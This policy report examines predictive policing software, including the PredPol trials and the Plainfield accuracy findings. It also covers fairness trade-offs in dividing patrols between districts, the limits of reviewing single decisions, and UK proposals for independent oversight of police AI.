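The R Street Institute, an American think tank, thinks this conflict of interest makes the result less convincing. In *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, it contrasts the trial with one by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, which used a different model. According to The Journalist's Resource, three police districts there used predictions while three carried on as usual. RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime. A police force buying such software could reasonably expect better forecasts of a few kinds of theft,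 but could not count on a reduction in theft.

### Who gets arrested in the squares

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the software led to biased arrests. The table shows their figures added up across the three divisions. They scaled up the software's figures for North Hollywood, where the trial had fewer software days than analyst days.

| | Analyst days | Software days |
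|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black people's share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino people's share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White people's share | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black people arrested inside the squares | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people arrested inside the squares | 67 | 112 |
| White people arrested inside the squares | 20 | 32 |

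Across the divisions, the software made almost no difference to how many people the police arrested or to their ethnicity. Any change in the ethnic mix of those arrested inside the squares could be explained by chance. PredPol's founders could fairly claim, as The Markup (2021) summarised their argument, that the software was no worse than human analysts, but these results do not show that it was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased in the first place.

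Proportions also leave out part of the burden. Arrests inside the squares nearly doubled, and those of Black people rose by 100. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to higher crime in the software's squares. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, police made 10.3 arrests per 100 reported crimes in the analyst's squares and 10.7 in the software's. In Foothill, the rate was lower under the software. Their explanation is reasonable, but if the crime count includes offences that patrols discovered, extra patrolling raises both arrests and recorded crime, and the ratio between them can stay the same while residents see far more police.

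The figures also leave out stops. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in a year and make about 24,000 arrests, which is fewer than two arrests for every 100 contacts. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on the rest. They think it unlikely that stops rose without arrests rising too, but arrests did rise inside the squares. Each additional arrest could have come with many additional stops that found nothing, and a study of arrests would not count the people stopped.

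The same residents would bear the burden of patrols repeatedly. Mohler and colleagues found that 97% of the software's squares in Southwest were on the list again the next day, and 62% were on it 30 days later. Analysts kept only 27% of their squares the next day and 3% after 30 days. At the trial's average of 31 minutes per square per day, a block that stayed on the list for a month would have received more than 15 hours of patrol. Analysts spread that time over many more streets. Switching from analysts to software may therefore concentrate the burden of patrols even if a division's total arrests don't change.

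Mohler and colleagues estimated that the software could save Los Angeles about $17 million a year compared with having no directed patrols. They counted the costs of crime to victims, to the police and courts, and to offenders, but not the harm to people whom police stopped for nothing. Research cited in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) suggests that stops do cause harm. Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped suffered more emotional distress, which led to more delinquent behaviour later. In New York, neighbourhoods where police used more force made fewer calls to the city's helpline for everyday problems. If residents also become less willing to report crimes, the software will lose the records that best protect it against a feedback loop. A police force can weigh these harms against fewer burglaries only if it records them.

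In an earlier investigation, The Markup found a pattern similar to Oakland's in PredPol's predictions for 38 places in the United States. The predictions fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the city or county as a whole. Poorer neighbourhoods may suffer more burglaries, so this does not by itself show that the forecasts were wrong. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with what happened.

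### The predictions in Plainfield

Patrols can make it hard to tell whether a forecast was right. If officers visit a square and no burglary follows, either the forecast was wrong or the officers scared the burglar away. Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, inadvertently avoided this problem because its police bought the software but said they never used it to direct patrols. The software made 23,760 predictions between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Officers were in the predicted square at the predicted time for 129 of them, which the department attributed to coincidence.

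The Markup removed those 129 and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. It counted a prediction as correct if the predicted type of crime happened in the square during that shift, which lasted just under 12 hours. It drew the squares slightly larger than the software had. Even so, fewer than 100 predictions were correct, which is less than 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

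These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It made about 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the types it forecast. If each crime had matched one prediction, a perfect forecaster would have scored about 1.4%. Los Angeles instead measured accuracy as the share of crimes that the squares caught. By that measure, the software caught 34 of the 336, or 10%, which The Markup judged slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A firmer verdict would require the share of crimes that randomly placed squares would have caught, which Mohler and colleagues put at 1% in Southwest.

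The low success rate matters more to residents than to the software's designers. An officer who followed the list in Plainfield would have gone to more than 200 squares for every one where the predicted crime occurred. Anyone stopped in the other squares would have had nothing to do with the forecast. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders and approved of its ideas, told The Markup that predicting crime where it does not occur is destructive, because bad things can happen wherever the police go.

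Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and later dropped the software. Captain David Guarino of the city's police thought the money could have gone to a summer mentoring programme for young people. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that had come directly from a prediction. They may simply not have kept track, since officers in a square marked by the software make arrests for what they see there.

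### Which systems police have dropped and kept

Elgin, Illinois, also gave up the program. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers often questioned the predictions, and that many believed they already knew much the same from experience. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

In September 2023, *WIRED* reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own product, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said that it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime. But it had bought a competing prediction program, HunchLab, in 2018, so software that directs patrols would remain available after the best-known brand closed.

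Some police forces now buy the same companies' tools without the predictions. San Ramon, California, chose the cheapest of three packages that Geolitica offered. The cheaper packages mapped where officers had been patrolling and let commanders choose patrol locations themselves. With such a map, a force could at least see how its patrols were distributed across neighbourhoods, which most of the departments could not or would not tell The Markup.

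A forecast can also guide responses other than patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, which combines crime records with land-use data, to find where serious assaults were most likely. Many had happened on vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

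## Can someone who reviews single decisions find or settle a trade-off between communities?

Someone who reviews single decisions can sometimes find a trade-off between communities, if the gap is large or she compares notes with colleagues, but she cannot settle it. A sergeant who checks tonight's patrol in one district sees a car, some streets and a few stops. To see the trade-off, she would need to know how many cars the other district got and what they achieved there. To settle it, she would also have to decide what the patrols are for, and she cannot work that out from crime data.

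### A hundred patrol shifts and two districts

A hypothetical city has two districts, A and B, each with 10,000 residents. Without patrols, A would have 60 crimes a week and B would have 40. The police have 100 patrol shifts a week. If x shifts go to A, they prevent 2√x crimes there, and the remaining shifts prevent √(100 − x) crimes in B, so each extra shift in a district prevents fewer crimes than the one before. The first 25 shifts in A prevent ten crimes a week, and the next 25 prevent only about four more. Every shift in either district also leads to five empty stops.

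If the police want to prevent as much crime as possible, they should move shifts to A until another one would prevent no more crime there than in B. An extra shift prevents about 1/√x crimes in A and 1/(2√(100 − x)) in B, and these are equal when x is 80. If the police instead want both districts to bear the same number of empty stops, each district should get 50 shifts. If they want both districts to end up with the same amount of crime, 60 − 2√x must equal 40 − √(100 − x), which happens only if every shift goes to A.

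| Aim | Shifts in A and B | Crimes prevented | Crimes left in A and B | Empty stops in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most crime | 80 and 20 | 22.4 | 42.1 and 35.5 | 400 and 100 |
| Spread empty stops equally | 50 and 50 | 21.2 | 45.9 and 32.9 | 250 and 250 |
| Leave equal crime in both districts | 100 and 0 | 20.0 | 40 and 40 | 500 and 0 |
| Give every crime an equal chance of being prevented | 36 and 64 | 20.0 | 48 and 32 | 180 and 320 |

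People could defend any of these splits in good faith. The 80/20 split would prevent about 60 more crimes a year across the city than 50/50. Someone who prefers 50/50 could argue that an innocent person in A should not face four times as many empty stops as one in B because of his address. A resident of A might support 100/0 because her district starts with 50% more crime than B and she thinks the state owes everyone the same safety. A resident of B might support 36/64 because the police would then prevent a fifth of the crime in each district, whereas 100/0 would leave her with no protection.

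Data can rule out some splits. For example, sending 20 shifts to A and 80 to B prevents only 17.9 crimes, and a 50/50 split does better on all four aims. Data can also show that moving from 80/20 to 50/50 would shift 7,800 empty stops a year from A to B and lead to those 60 extra crimes. But no further data would show whether that is a good exchange. A commander who cared only about crime could justify 50/50 only by counting a crime in B as twice as bad as one in A, so anyone who chooses it is probably giving weight to the stops.

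### Research on dividing a scarce resource

The last row of the table adapts a rule from *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that two people who commit the same crime in different districts should have roughly equal chances of arrest. The table applies the same idea to preventing crimes.

To use their rule, a police force must make an assumption about how officers choose whom to stop. If officers stop people at random, an offender's chance of arrest depends only on the share of residents they stop. Equal chances would then require officers in proportion to population, whatever the crime rate, and the invented city would return to a 50/50 split. If officers stop only offenders, the fair share depends on how much crime each district has. Elzayn and colleagues treat real policing as somewhere between these extremes, so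 people who disagree about how accurately the police stop suspects will also disagree about which split is fair. The rule also places no limits on how officers treat people who have done nothing wrong, so a city that adopted it alone would give no weight to stops of innocent people.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the rule on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016. They calculated how many fewer crimes officers would catch if the chances of arrest had to be similar everywhere. With 400 officers, the city could limit the gap between districts to four percentage points without catching fewer crimes. With 50 officers, it had to allow a gap of ten points. These figures are optimistic because the researchers assumed that officers stop only offenders and that patrols do not change how much crime people commit. If officers stopped people at random, exact equality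 could greatly reduce the number of offenders caught. In a city of ten equal districts with all its crime in one of them, dividing officers equally would catch only a tenth as many offenders as sending them all to that district.

Allowing a small gap between the districts also helps in the invented city. With 95 shifts in A and 5 in B, the districts are left with 40.5 and 37.8 crimes, and the patrols prevent 21.7 crimes instead of 20. That recovers nearly three-quarters of the prevention lost by requiring exact equality, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

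In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compared two common methods governments use to rank people or places. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the most urgent category before moving to the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget. They proved that under strict ranking, the gap between groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as resources shrink.

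Suppose that 100 homeless households are in the most urgent category, 100 are in the next, and most of the first hundred belong to one ethnic group. With 150 homes, strict ranking houses all of the first category and half of the second, so a household in the first is twice as likely to get a home. With 110 homes, it houses all of the first and a tenth of the second, so a household in the first is ten times as likely to get one. If the categories received fixed shares of 60% and 40% of the homes, the first would be 1.5 times as likely in both cases. A daily list of the 20 highest-scoring squares for police to patrol is also a strict ranking, and the square in 21st place gets nothing even if its score is almost the same as that of the 20th.

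Moon and Guha also found that different measures of a gap reflect different parts of people's experience. If only 50 homes are available, strict ranking houses half of the first category and none of the second. The difference between their chances falls from 90 percentage points to 50, even though the second category now has no chance of a home.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied yes-or-no decisions such as loans, and asked which rules cannot be made fairer without performing worse. They call this set of rules the frontier. They found that it depends on the population, on what the decision-maker and the people affected stand to gain or lose, and on the chosen measure of fairness, but not on how engineers build the software. In the invented city, the frontier runs from 50/50 to 80/20 if fairness means equal empty stops, and from 80/20 to 100/0 if it means equal remaining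 crime. So someone must choose what fairness means before an analyst can draw the frontier, and the analyst must then ask someone to choose a point on it.

Preventing crime and treating areas equally do not always conflict. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulated burglaries under several patrol plans. The plan that prevented the most crime also left every area with the same amount, while police who stayed in fixed places pushed some of the burglaries elsewhere. But the best plan required complete, up-to-the-minute crime data, and the researchers compared the plans on crime alone. In a simulation in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024), police response times differed between 20 busy places and 99 quieter ones in every setting tested. The researchers could penalise the software differently for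 each group of places, but a real police force would have to decide how large the penalties should be.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Mathematicians have proved that some common measures of fairness conflict when software scores individuals. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe three main criteria for comparing groups. Independence requires the software to flag the same share of each group. Separation requires the same error rates in each group. Sufficiency requires that the same share of flagged people in each group turn out to offend.

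Suppose that police software scores 1,000 people in each of two districts and flags those it considers likely to offend:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will offend | 300 | 100 |
| People flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged people who will offend | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged people who will not offend | 120 | 40 |
| Share of non-offenders flagged | 120 of 700 (17%) | 40 of 900 (4%) |

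The software meets the sufficiency criterion because 60% of the people it flags in each district will offend. It also flags 60% of the offenders in each district. But it fails the separation criterion because an innocent person in district A is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in district B. It also fails the independence criterion because it flags 30% of people in A and 10% in B.

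Better programming would not remove the conflict. The share of non-offenders flagged is always

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

where p is the share of people who will offend, v is the share of flagged people who will offend, and s is the share of offenders whom the software flags. If v and s are the same in both districts and p is not, the result has to differ, unless the software never flags an innocent person. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) credits the general proofs that the three criteria conflict to Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017. The proofs concern scores for people, so they do not apply directly to patrol maps, but the police face the same kind of choice in the two-district city, where they cannot equalise both stops and remaining crime.

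Benítez-Peña and colleagues also review conflicts between group fairness and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. If software uses one cut-off for everyone, it treats similar people alike but may accept one group more often. If it uses a different cut-off for each group to equalise acceptance rates, two similar people in different groups may get different decisions.

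This conflict makes a reviewer of single decisions less useful than she might appear. A conscientious caseworker will probably try to treat each file like similar files, which is individual fairness. Doing this perfectly may preserve the gap between the groups.

### What a person who checks one decision can see

The argument that such a reviewer cannot help with a group-level trade-off has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

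One premise, that no single decision looks wrong, holds exactly in the two-district city. Under the 80/20 split, every shift in either district brings five empty stops, and the average shift prevents about 0.22 crimes in both A and B. A sergeant who examined one shift from each district would find them identical. The districts differ only in how many shifts they get, and the record of a single shift doesn't include that number.

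A person who sees a few cases at a time also cannot detect a small gap between groups. Suppose that software wrongly refuses 12% of valid housing claims from A and 10% from B. A caseworker who checks 50 valid claims from each should expect to find about six errors from A and five from B. Chance would easily hide this difference, since A would show no more errors than B in more than two out of five such samples.

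Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to work out how many cases an audit needs. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices put 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

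If the caseworker checked 20 claims a day, half from each district, she would need more than a year and a half to check the required 7,700, and she would have to know the right answer to each one. She would need more claims if the groups were unequal, about 22,700 if only one in ten came from A.

This premise depends heavily on the size of the gap. To tell an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, she would need only about 200 claims from each district, which she could check in a month. An experienced caseworker might well notice a gap that large. But an outside auditor needs just as many cases as she does, and a very small community may never have enough for anyone to detect a gap. In the patrol example, no sample of shifts would be large enough, because the number of empty stops per shift is the same in both districts.

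The premise about authority is stronger, because it would hold even if the reviewer knew everything. Suppose a sergeant in A thinks her district has too many patrols and cancels five of its 80 shifts. If she has no power to send the cars to B, A has 25 fewer empty stops and about half a crime more each week, and B gains nothing. She has made a different trade-off, between stops and crime within A, perhaps without meaning to. Her override could help B only if someone above her moved the cars.

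The remaining premise, that nobody has an individual decision to appeal, is true of patrol maps in general but clearest for people who get too few patrols. If the city chooses 100/0 and sends every patrol car to A, a woman in B whose home is burgled does not even have a police stop to complain about.

### Huq's case for reviewing overall performance

Huq argues for testing a tool as a whole instead of "retail" review of single cases, partly because of who appeals. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche article for general readers, he gives the example of the International Baccalaureate. In 2020, it cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of 175,000 students from their coursework and past data, including data from their schools. Huq thinks appeals are a poor way to find a system's faults because families with more money or knowledge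 would be more likely to appeal against low grades.

Appeals would also rarely correct grades that were too high, because students do not usually appeal against them. If the estimates favoured wealthier schools, individual appeals would leave that advantage in place and might increase it.

Michigan's MiDAS system shows the value and limits of involving people in automated decisions. The state, which has large penalties for fraud, introduced it in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. The agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. An investigation found that the software had labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015 and that about 85% of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were false. Huq calls this not much better than flipping a coin. It is still a large improvement for the people accused, although the two groups of claims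 may have differed in other ways. The overall error rate became known only because someone counted errors across thousands of claims.

Huq would use a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to check whether a tool's design produces many errors, whether those errors fall mostly on vulnerable people, and whether the designer can justify its choices given the best available technology. This means examining both the software's code and its behaviour in use. He argues that individual rights do little to correct an imbalance of power, citing the rights of American criminal defendants, which have had limited effect because the state can often find another way to get what it wants.

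His argument about finding faults is persuasive, but he is mostly concerned with errors, and the 80/20 map has none. An auditor with perfect data would report that the software did exactly what the police asked and that district A had four times as many empty stops as district B. That report would reveal the trade-off, but someone with a legitimate claim to speak for both districts would still have to settle it.

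A reviewer of the whole system can sometimes make the choice easier by showing that a different rule would be better for both communities. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops a test of whether another rule would be more accurate for both groups without being less fair. If one exists, a government should usually prefer it, whichever group the government cares about more. American employment law similarly makes a hiring practice that disadvantages one group unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer as well.

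The test also allows for missing outcomes, such as what would have happened if a judge had released a defendant instead of keeping them in jail. It is new, and Liu and colleagues are still preparing applications to real data. It has to compare the existing rule with every possible alternative, which nobody could do from a single file.

### What reviewers of single decisions can still do

Reviewers can pool what they know. If 20 caseworkers each checked 20 housing claims a day and recorded the results in the same way, together they would have the 7,700 claims they need in about a month. Sergeants in the two districts could add up their empty stops and find 400 in one and 100 in the other. The statistical premise therefore applies only to reviewers who work alone. But once reviewers pool their records, they are reviewing the whole system, and someone has to give them the time and a common form.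 They are also limited to the cases that reach them, so if they see only the claims that people appeal, pooling gives them a larger sample with the same bias.

A commander in charge of both districts already sees the totals and has the authority to move cars between them. *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* (2024) describes a police department that rejected a map of patrol zones even though the map balanced officers' workloads as evenly as possible. The map ignored traffic, and its boundaries cut off access to some highways. This is good evidence that people can catch serious mistakes in an automated plan. But the department was judging a plan for the whole area, so the case supports giving someone a view of the whole area more than checking patrols one at a time.

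The commander's view also has gaps, because she can count shifts and arrests but not crimes that didn't happen. In a real city, she wouldn't have the formula 2√x either. She may have no figures for empty stops, and her superiors are more likely to ask her about burglaries. Even with good figures, she would be choosing between the residents of A and B, who had not asked her to do so.

The best reason to keep reviewers local is that their knowledge of an area can correct bad data. In Elzayn and colleagues' model, the software learns only about the crimes that officers discover, which creates the risk of a feedback loop. If the software is about to send nobody to some district, it repeats the previous day's plan instead, because otherwise its mistakes about that district might never be corrected. A sergeant who has worked in B for years may know something the software would take months to learn,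 or that no patrol would discover.

Suppose she knows that people in B report only four out of five crimes, so the true number is 50 a week, not 40. If patrols prevent as many crimes as before, the split that equalises crime between the districts changes from 100/0 to 64/36, and B gets 36 shifts instead of none. The 80/20 and 50/50 splits stay the same. Her knowledge would therefore greatly change the split in a city that had already decided to equalise crime, but not in one that had decided to equalise empty stops.

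## How would independent review work, and who should have the final say?

The main proposals for independent review differ on when it happens, what the reviewers see, and who makes the final decision. For a patrol system, it would probably be best if an outside reviewer established the facts and elected representatives chose between the communities, within limits that a regulator can enforce. No British body does this yet.

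### Five designs

In the first of the two stages Green proposes, an agency writes a report justifying a system before switching it on. The agency first asks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it is so unjust that no amount of accuracy or supervision could make it acceptable. If not, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Trust depends on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, an outcome that can be measured reasonably well, and openness about the code and training data. Software can do most of the work when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement. When the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision mainly to people and use software only where research shows that it helps them.

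An agency that plans to have staff check the software must also show that the staff can do it. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system. None of the existing policies he surveyed required such tests before launch. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

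In the second stage, the report goes to the public or its representatives. A city could copy the Cambridge ordinance, under which the council votes and can reject the plan. A state or federal agency could use notice-and-comment, the procedure American agencies use to make regulations. The agency would publish its plan, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them, and a court could check whether it had done so. Notice-and-comment gives residents much less power, because the agency still decides, and residents who object can only hope to change its mind or win a lawsuit.

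Forecasting burglaries for a patrol map is close to a pure prediction problem, the kind of task Green thinks may suit machine learning. He would leave people to decide how many patrols each district gets, because that means balancing the forecast against other considerations. But he might reject the map, because he counts predictive policing among the uses that governments should ban outright.

Canada's directive on automated decisions relies on publicity. Federal agencies must publish an impact assessment before they launch a system. For systems above the lowest of four impact levels, they must also get a review from experts, such as academics or a firm they hire, and publish at least a summary of the findings. Nobody votes on the system, and the agency chooses its own reviewers. The design is still useful because it gives journalists and opposition politicians a document to question.

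*AI in policing*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, centres on statutory standards. JUSTICE wants the government to set up an independent central body that writes mandatory technical and governance standards into codes of practice, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science. The body would help police forces test tools against the standards, make sure that suppliers meet them, and include a citizens' panel or assembly. With common standards, the regulator would not have to rule on every purchase, and all 43 forces in England and Wales would follow the same rules. Such standards work better for error rates than for trade-offs, because it is hard to write a national code that settles how many fruitless stops one district should tolerate.

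Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, a February 2026 submission from the research project PROBabLE Futures, propose a permit system. Using the technologies it covers would be an offence unless the user met the legal requirements, as with the surveillance powers in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The requirements would increase with the risk:

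- For a low-risk use, such as a camera that switches on when it detects a person, the user would follow a code of practice and fill in a public register.
- For a medium-risk use, such as searching recorded footage for a face, the user would also notify the regulator and register the results of a scientific evaluation.
- For a high-risk use, such as live facial recognition, the regulator would have to accept the science, certify the product and authorise the particular use.

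The regulator could inspect forces, issue enforcement orders and prosecute. Oswald and colleagues expect that emotion detection and lie detectors would not get authorisation, because their science is unsound. Their scheme covers biometric, behavioural and bodily information, and images of people's possessions. A burglary forecast uses dates and addresses, so a force could argue that it needs no authorisation. In its own response to the consultation, JUSTICE (2026) asked for a law that also covers tools that profile "individuals or groups", which would come closer to covering a patrol map.

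A later audit examines a system already in use. For example, the ICO audited five police forces' use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Auditors can study what happened instead of what the supplier predicted, but only if someone kept records. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that when the police inspectorate looked at searches of recorded images, it found that forces were not keeping records of how they used the technology.

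| Design | What starts the review | What the reviewers examine | What they can do about a bad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval | A plan to adopt a system | The agency's written justification and test results | Reject it, if a council votes |
| Impact assessment with peer review | A plan to launch a system | The agency's own assessment and the system | Criticise it in public |
| Statutory standards | A purchase, or a suspected breach | Test results, compared with the code | Require changes, if the law gives them that power |
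| Prior authorisation | An application for a high-risk use | The science, the product and the intended use | Refuse permission, and prosecute anyone who goes ahead |
| Later audit | A schedule, a complaint or a scandal | Records of actual use | Usually, recommend changes |

A patrol system needs a review before launch, because later changes cannot undo a year of unnecessary stops. It also needs one after launch, because reviewers can count the stops only once officers have made them.

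### PoliceAI and its register

The government launched PoliceAI, the National Centre for AI in Policing, on 10 June 2026 to serve forces in England and Wales. It has £75 million over three years (Science & Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). Its AI Lab will test tools for accuracy and performance in British conditions, and other staff will help forces buy and adopt them. According to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the centre will not judge whether it is ethical for forces to use a tool, and chief officers will make that decision. PoliceAI could therefore tell a chief constable how often a burglary forecast was right, but not whether one district should have more patrols than another.

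The centre is separate from the forces that use the tools, which helps because a force that has already paid for a product has a reason to favour it. But the centre is not independent of the police or the government. The College of Policing hosts it, and the government plans to move it into a new National Police Service. The Home Office funds it through a grant that sets its annual objectives in line with the Home Secretary's priorities, and its director ultimately answers to her. The interim director, Alex Murray, previously led on AI for the National Police Chiefs' Council.

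PoliceAI is also responsible for spreading the tools it tests. Ministers expect it to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. The head of the College of Policing wants it to evaluate tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing", as quoted in Statewatch's *England and Wales*. Staff under that pressure may test a tool honestly and still find it hard to recommend that nobody use it. JUSTICE's *Policing White Paper* (2026) welcomes the centre but insists that it must be independent, and calls for published evaluations, impact assessments and continuing public participation.

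The planned public register will show what each police AI tool does, why the force uses it, its risks and how the force reduces them. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government promised a first version by autumn 2026. Statewatch criticises the plan because the entries will probably follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so forces could withhold details on commercial or law enforcement grounds. It also says that forces appear to have no legal duty to fill in the register, although the government "expects" all chief constables to do so and promises to act if they do not. The PROBabLE Futures researchers have compiled their own list of 70 uses of AI in policing and criminal justice, at least 27 of them in active use.

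A resident could learn from an entry in the register that her police force uses software to forecast burglaries, but not how many people officers had stopped on her street because of the forecasts. The register cannot replace a review, though it may prompt one by showing what there is to examine.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a watchdog closer to the regulator that JUSTICE and the PROBabLE Futures researchers want. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises that the watchdog will advise on standards, scrutinise forces and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology. The watchdog would also take over several existing roles. The Home Office's *Options assessment* describes the present arrangements as a "patchwork" that includes the data protection regulator, the police inspectorate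 and several commissioners.

According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the new law will cover "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", so it may leave out patrol maps. It is also unclear who will judge individual tools. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asks in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026) who will decide whether a technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. The government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when he published the statement.

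### A review of a patrol system

Suppose a police force wants to replace its analysts' burglary maps with software. The city has three districts, North, Centre and South, and the force has 1,200 hours of directed patrol a month. An independent reviewer could proceed as follows.

She would begin with the purpose. The force should state which crimes it wants to prevent and what it would do without the software, since the alternative might be better street lighting and not just the old maps. It should also say how it will measure success. Oswald and colleagues warn against relying on the number of arrests, which leaves out costs and what happens afterwards. Arrests would be an especially poor measure for a burglary map, because a patrol can scare a burglar away without arresting anyone.

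Next the reviewer would check the data by asking how many records came from victims and how many from officers, where officers had patrolled, and whether victims in some districts are less likely to report burglaries. If the force could not separate victims' reports from officers' discoveries, as Plainfield could not, she should stop the review until it could. Otherwise nobody could tell whether earlier patrols were skewing the forecasts.

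She would then run the software on last year's records and compare it with the alternatives. In this city there were 2,000 burglaries, and officers make about one empty stop for every ten hours of patrol:

| Plan | Last year's burglaries in the chosen squares | Monthly patrol hours in North, Centre and South | Expected empty stops a month in North, Centre and South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' maps | 100 | 400, 400 and 400 | 40, 40 and 40 |
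| Software | 180 | 900, 200 and 100 | 90, 20 and 10 |
| Software, with no more than half the hours in one district | 160 | 600, 300 and 300 | 60, 30 and 30 |

Each year, the limit on hours would leave 20 more burglaries outside the chosen squares. It would also spare North 360 empty stops, but add 120 in Centre and 240 in South. The reviewer should present all three plans to whoever has authority to choose, such as the city council.

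Before the patrols start, the reviewer and the force should agree on a stopping rule, a result that will suspend the system without further argument. They might suspend it if North has more than 75 empty stops in a month, since they expect 60. But the number would exceed 75 by chance in about one month in 40, so the force would have roughly a one-in-four risk each year of suspending a system that was working as planned. Requiring two such months in a row would reduce that risk to below 1%. If commanders ignored the limit and North had 90 empty stops a month, the stricter rule would still lead to suspension within two months nearly nine times out of ten. Real stops often come in bursts, for example after a stabbing, so the reviewer would need to test the rule against past months.

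The benefits of the patrols are harder to measure than the stops. If patrols prevented a quarter of the burglaries in their squares, the city would have 40 fewer in a year, but a total of 2,000 can easily rise or fall by that many by chance. The reviewer could ask for a longer list of squares and have half of them drawn at random for patrol each day. If each half would otherwise have 160 burglaries in a year and patrols prevented a quarter, the patrolled half would have 120 and the other half 160, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If patrols prevented only a tenth, the patrolled half would have 144, and the gap would be too small for anyone to be confident that patrols had prevented any.

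A year is therefore a reasonable time to wait before re-examining the system in this city, although a small benefit would take longer to detect. The permission should lapse then unless the council renews it. Otherwise a system that nobody has time to re-examine will keep running. The force should have to return to the council sooner if the supplier changes the forecasting method or the force starts using the software to forecast other crimes.

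### Objections to independent review

Critics can object that unelected experts should not choose between communities. In the example, the reviewer presents the plans and the council chooses. That answers much of the objection, but she still influences the result. She decided to count burglaries and empty stops, and if she had also counted how safe people feel at night, the council might have chosen another plan. Oswald and colleagues make a similar point about facial recognition, where whoever sets the threshold for a match is also judging which errors are acceptable. The council should therefore approve the list of measures before the testing starts.

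Prior authorisation is harder to defend against this objection. A regulator deciding whether a patrol map is "proportionate" has to weigh stops in North against burglaries across the city, without a mandate from the people of North or of the city as a whole. It can properly refuse authorisation if the forecast doesn't work or the force keeps no records. But if it refuses because North has too many stops, it should be applying a limit that elected officials have set.

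A regulator may also start to see things the way the forces it regulates do, or may run out of money. The PROBabLE Futures researchers heard in interviews that rigorous testing can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to accept the supplier's assurances. A central body could test once for everyone. If all 43 forces bought the same £500,000 tool and each spent 30% of that on testing, they would pay £6.45 million for largely the same tests. The saving would be smaller for patrol software, because its results depend on each force's records. Oswald and colleagues also suggest licensing university laboratories to test tools, but a laboratory that needs police data and contracts could also become too friendly with the forces.

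Money is also a problem locally. JUSTICE warns that police scrutiny is passing from elected Police and Crime Commissioners to local authorities that are already short of funds and will get no extra money for the work. Underfunding a permit office makes police forces wait, but underfunding an auditor means that audits don't happen, and the public may never notice. The cheapest protection is to publish the reviewer's data and methods, so that a university or newspaper can find what the reviewer missed.

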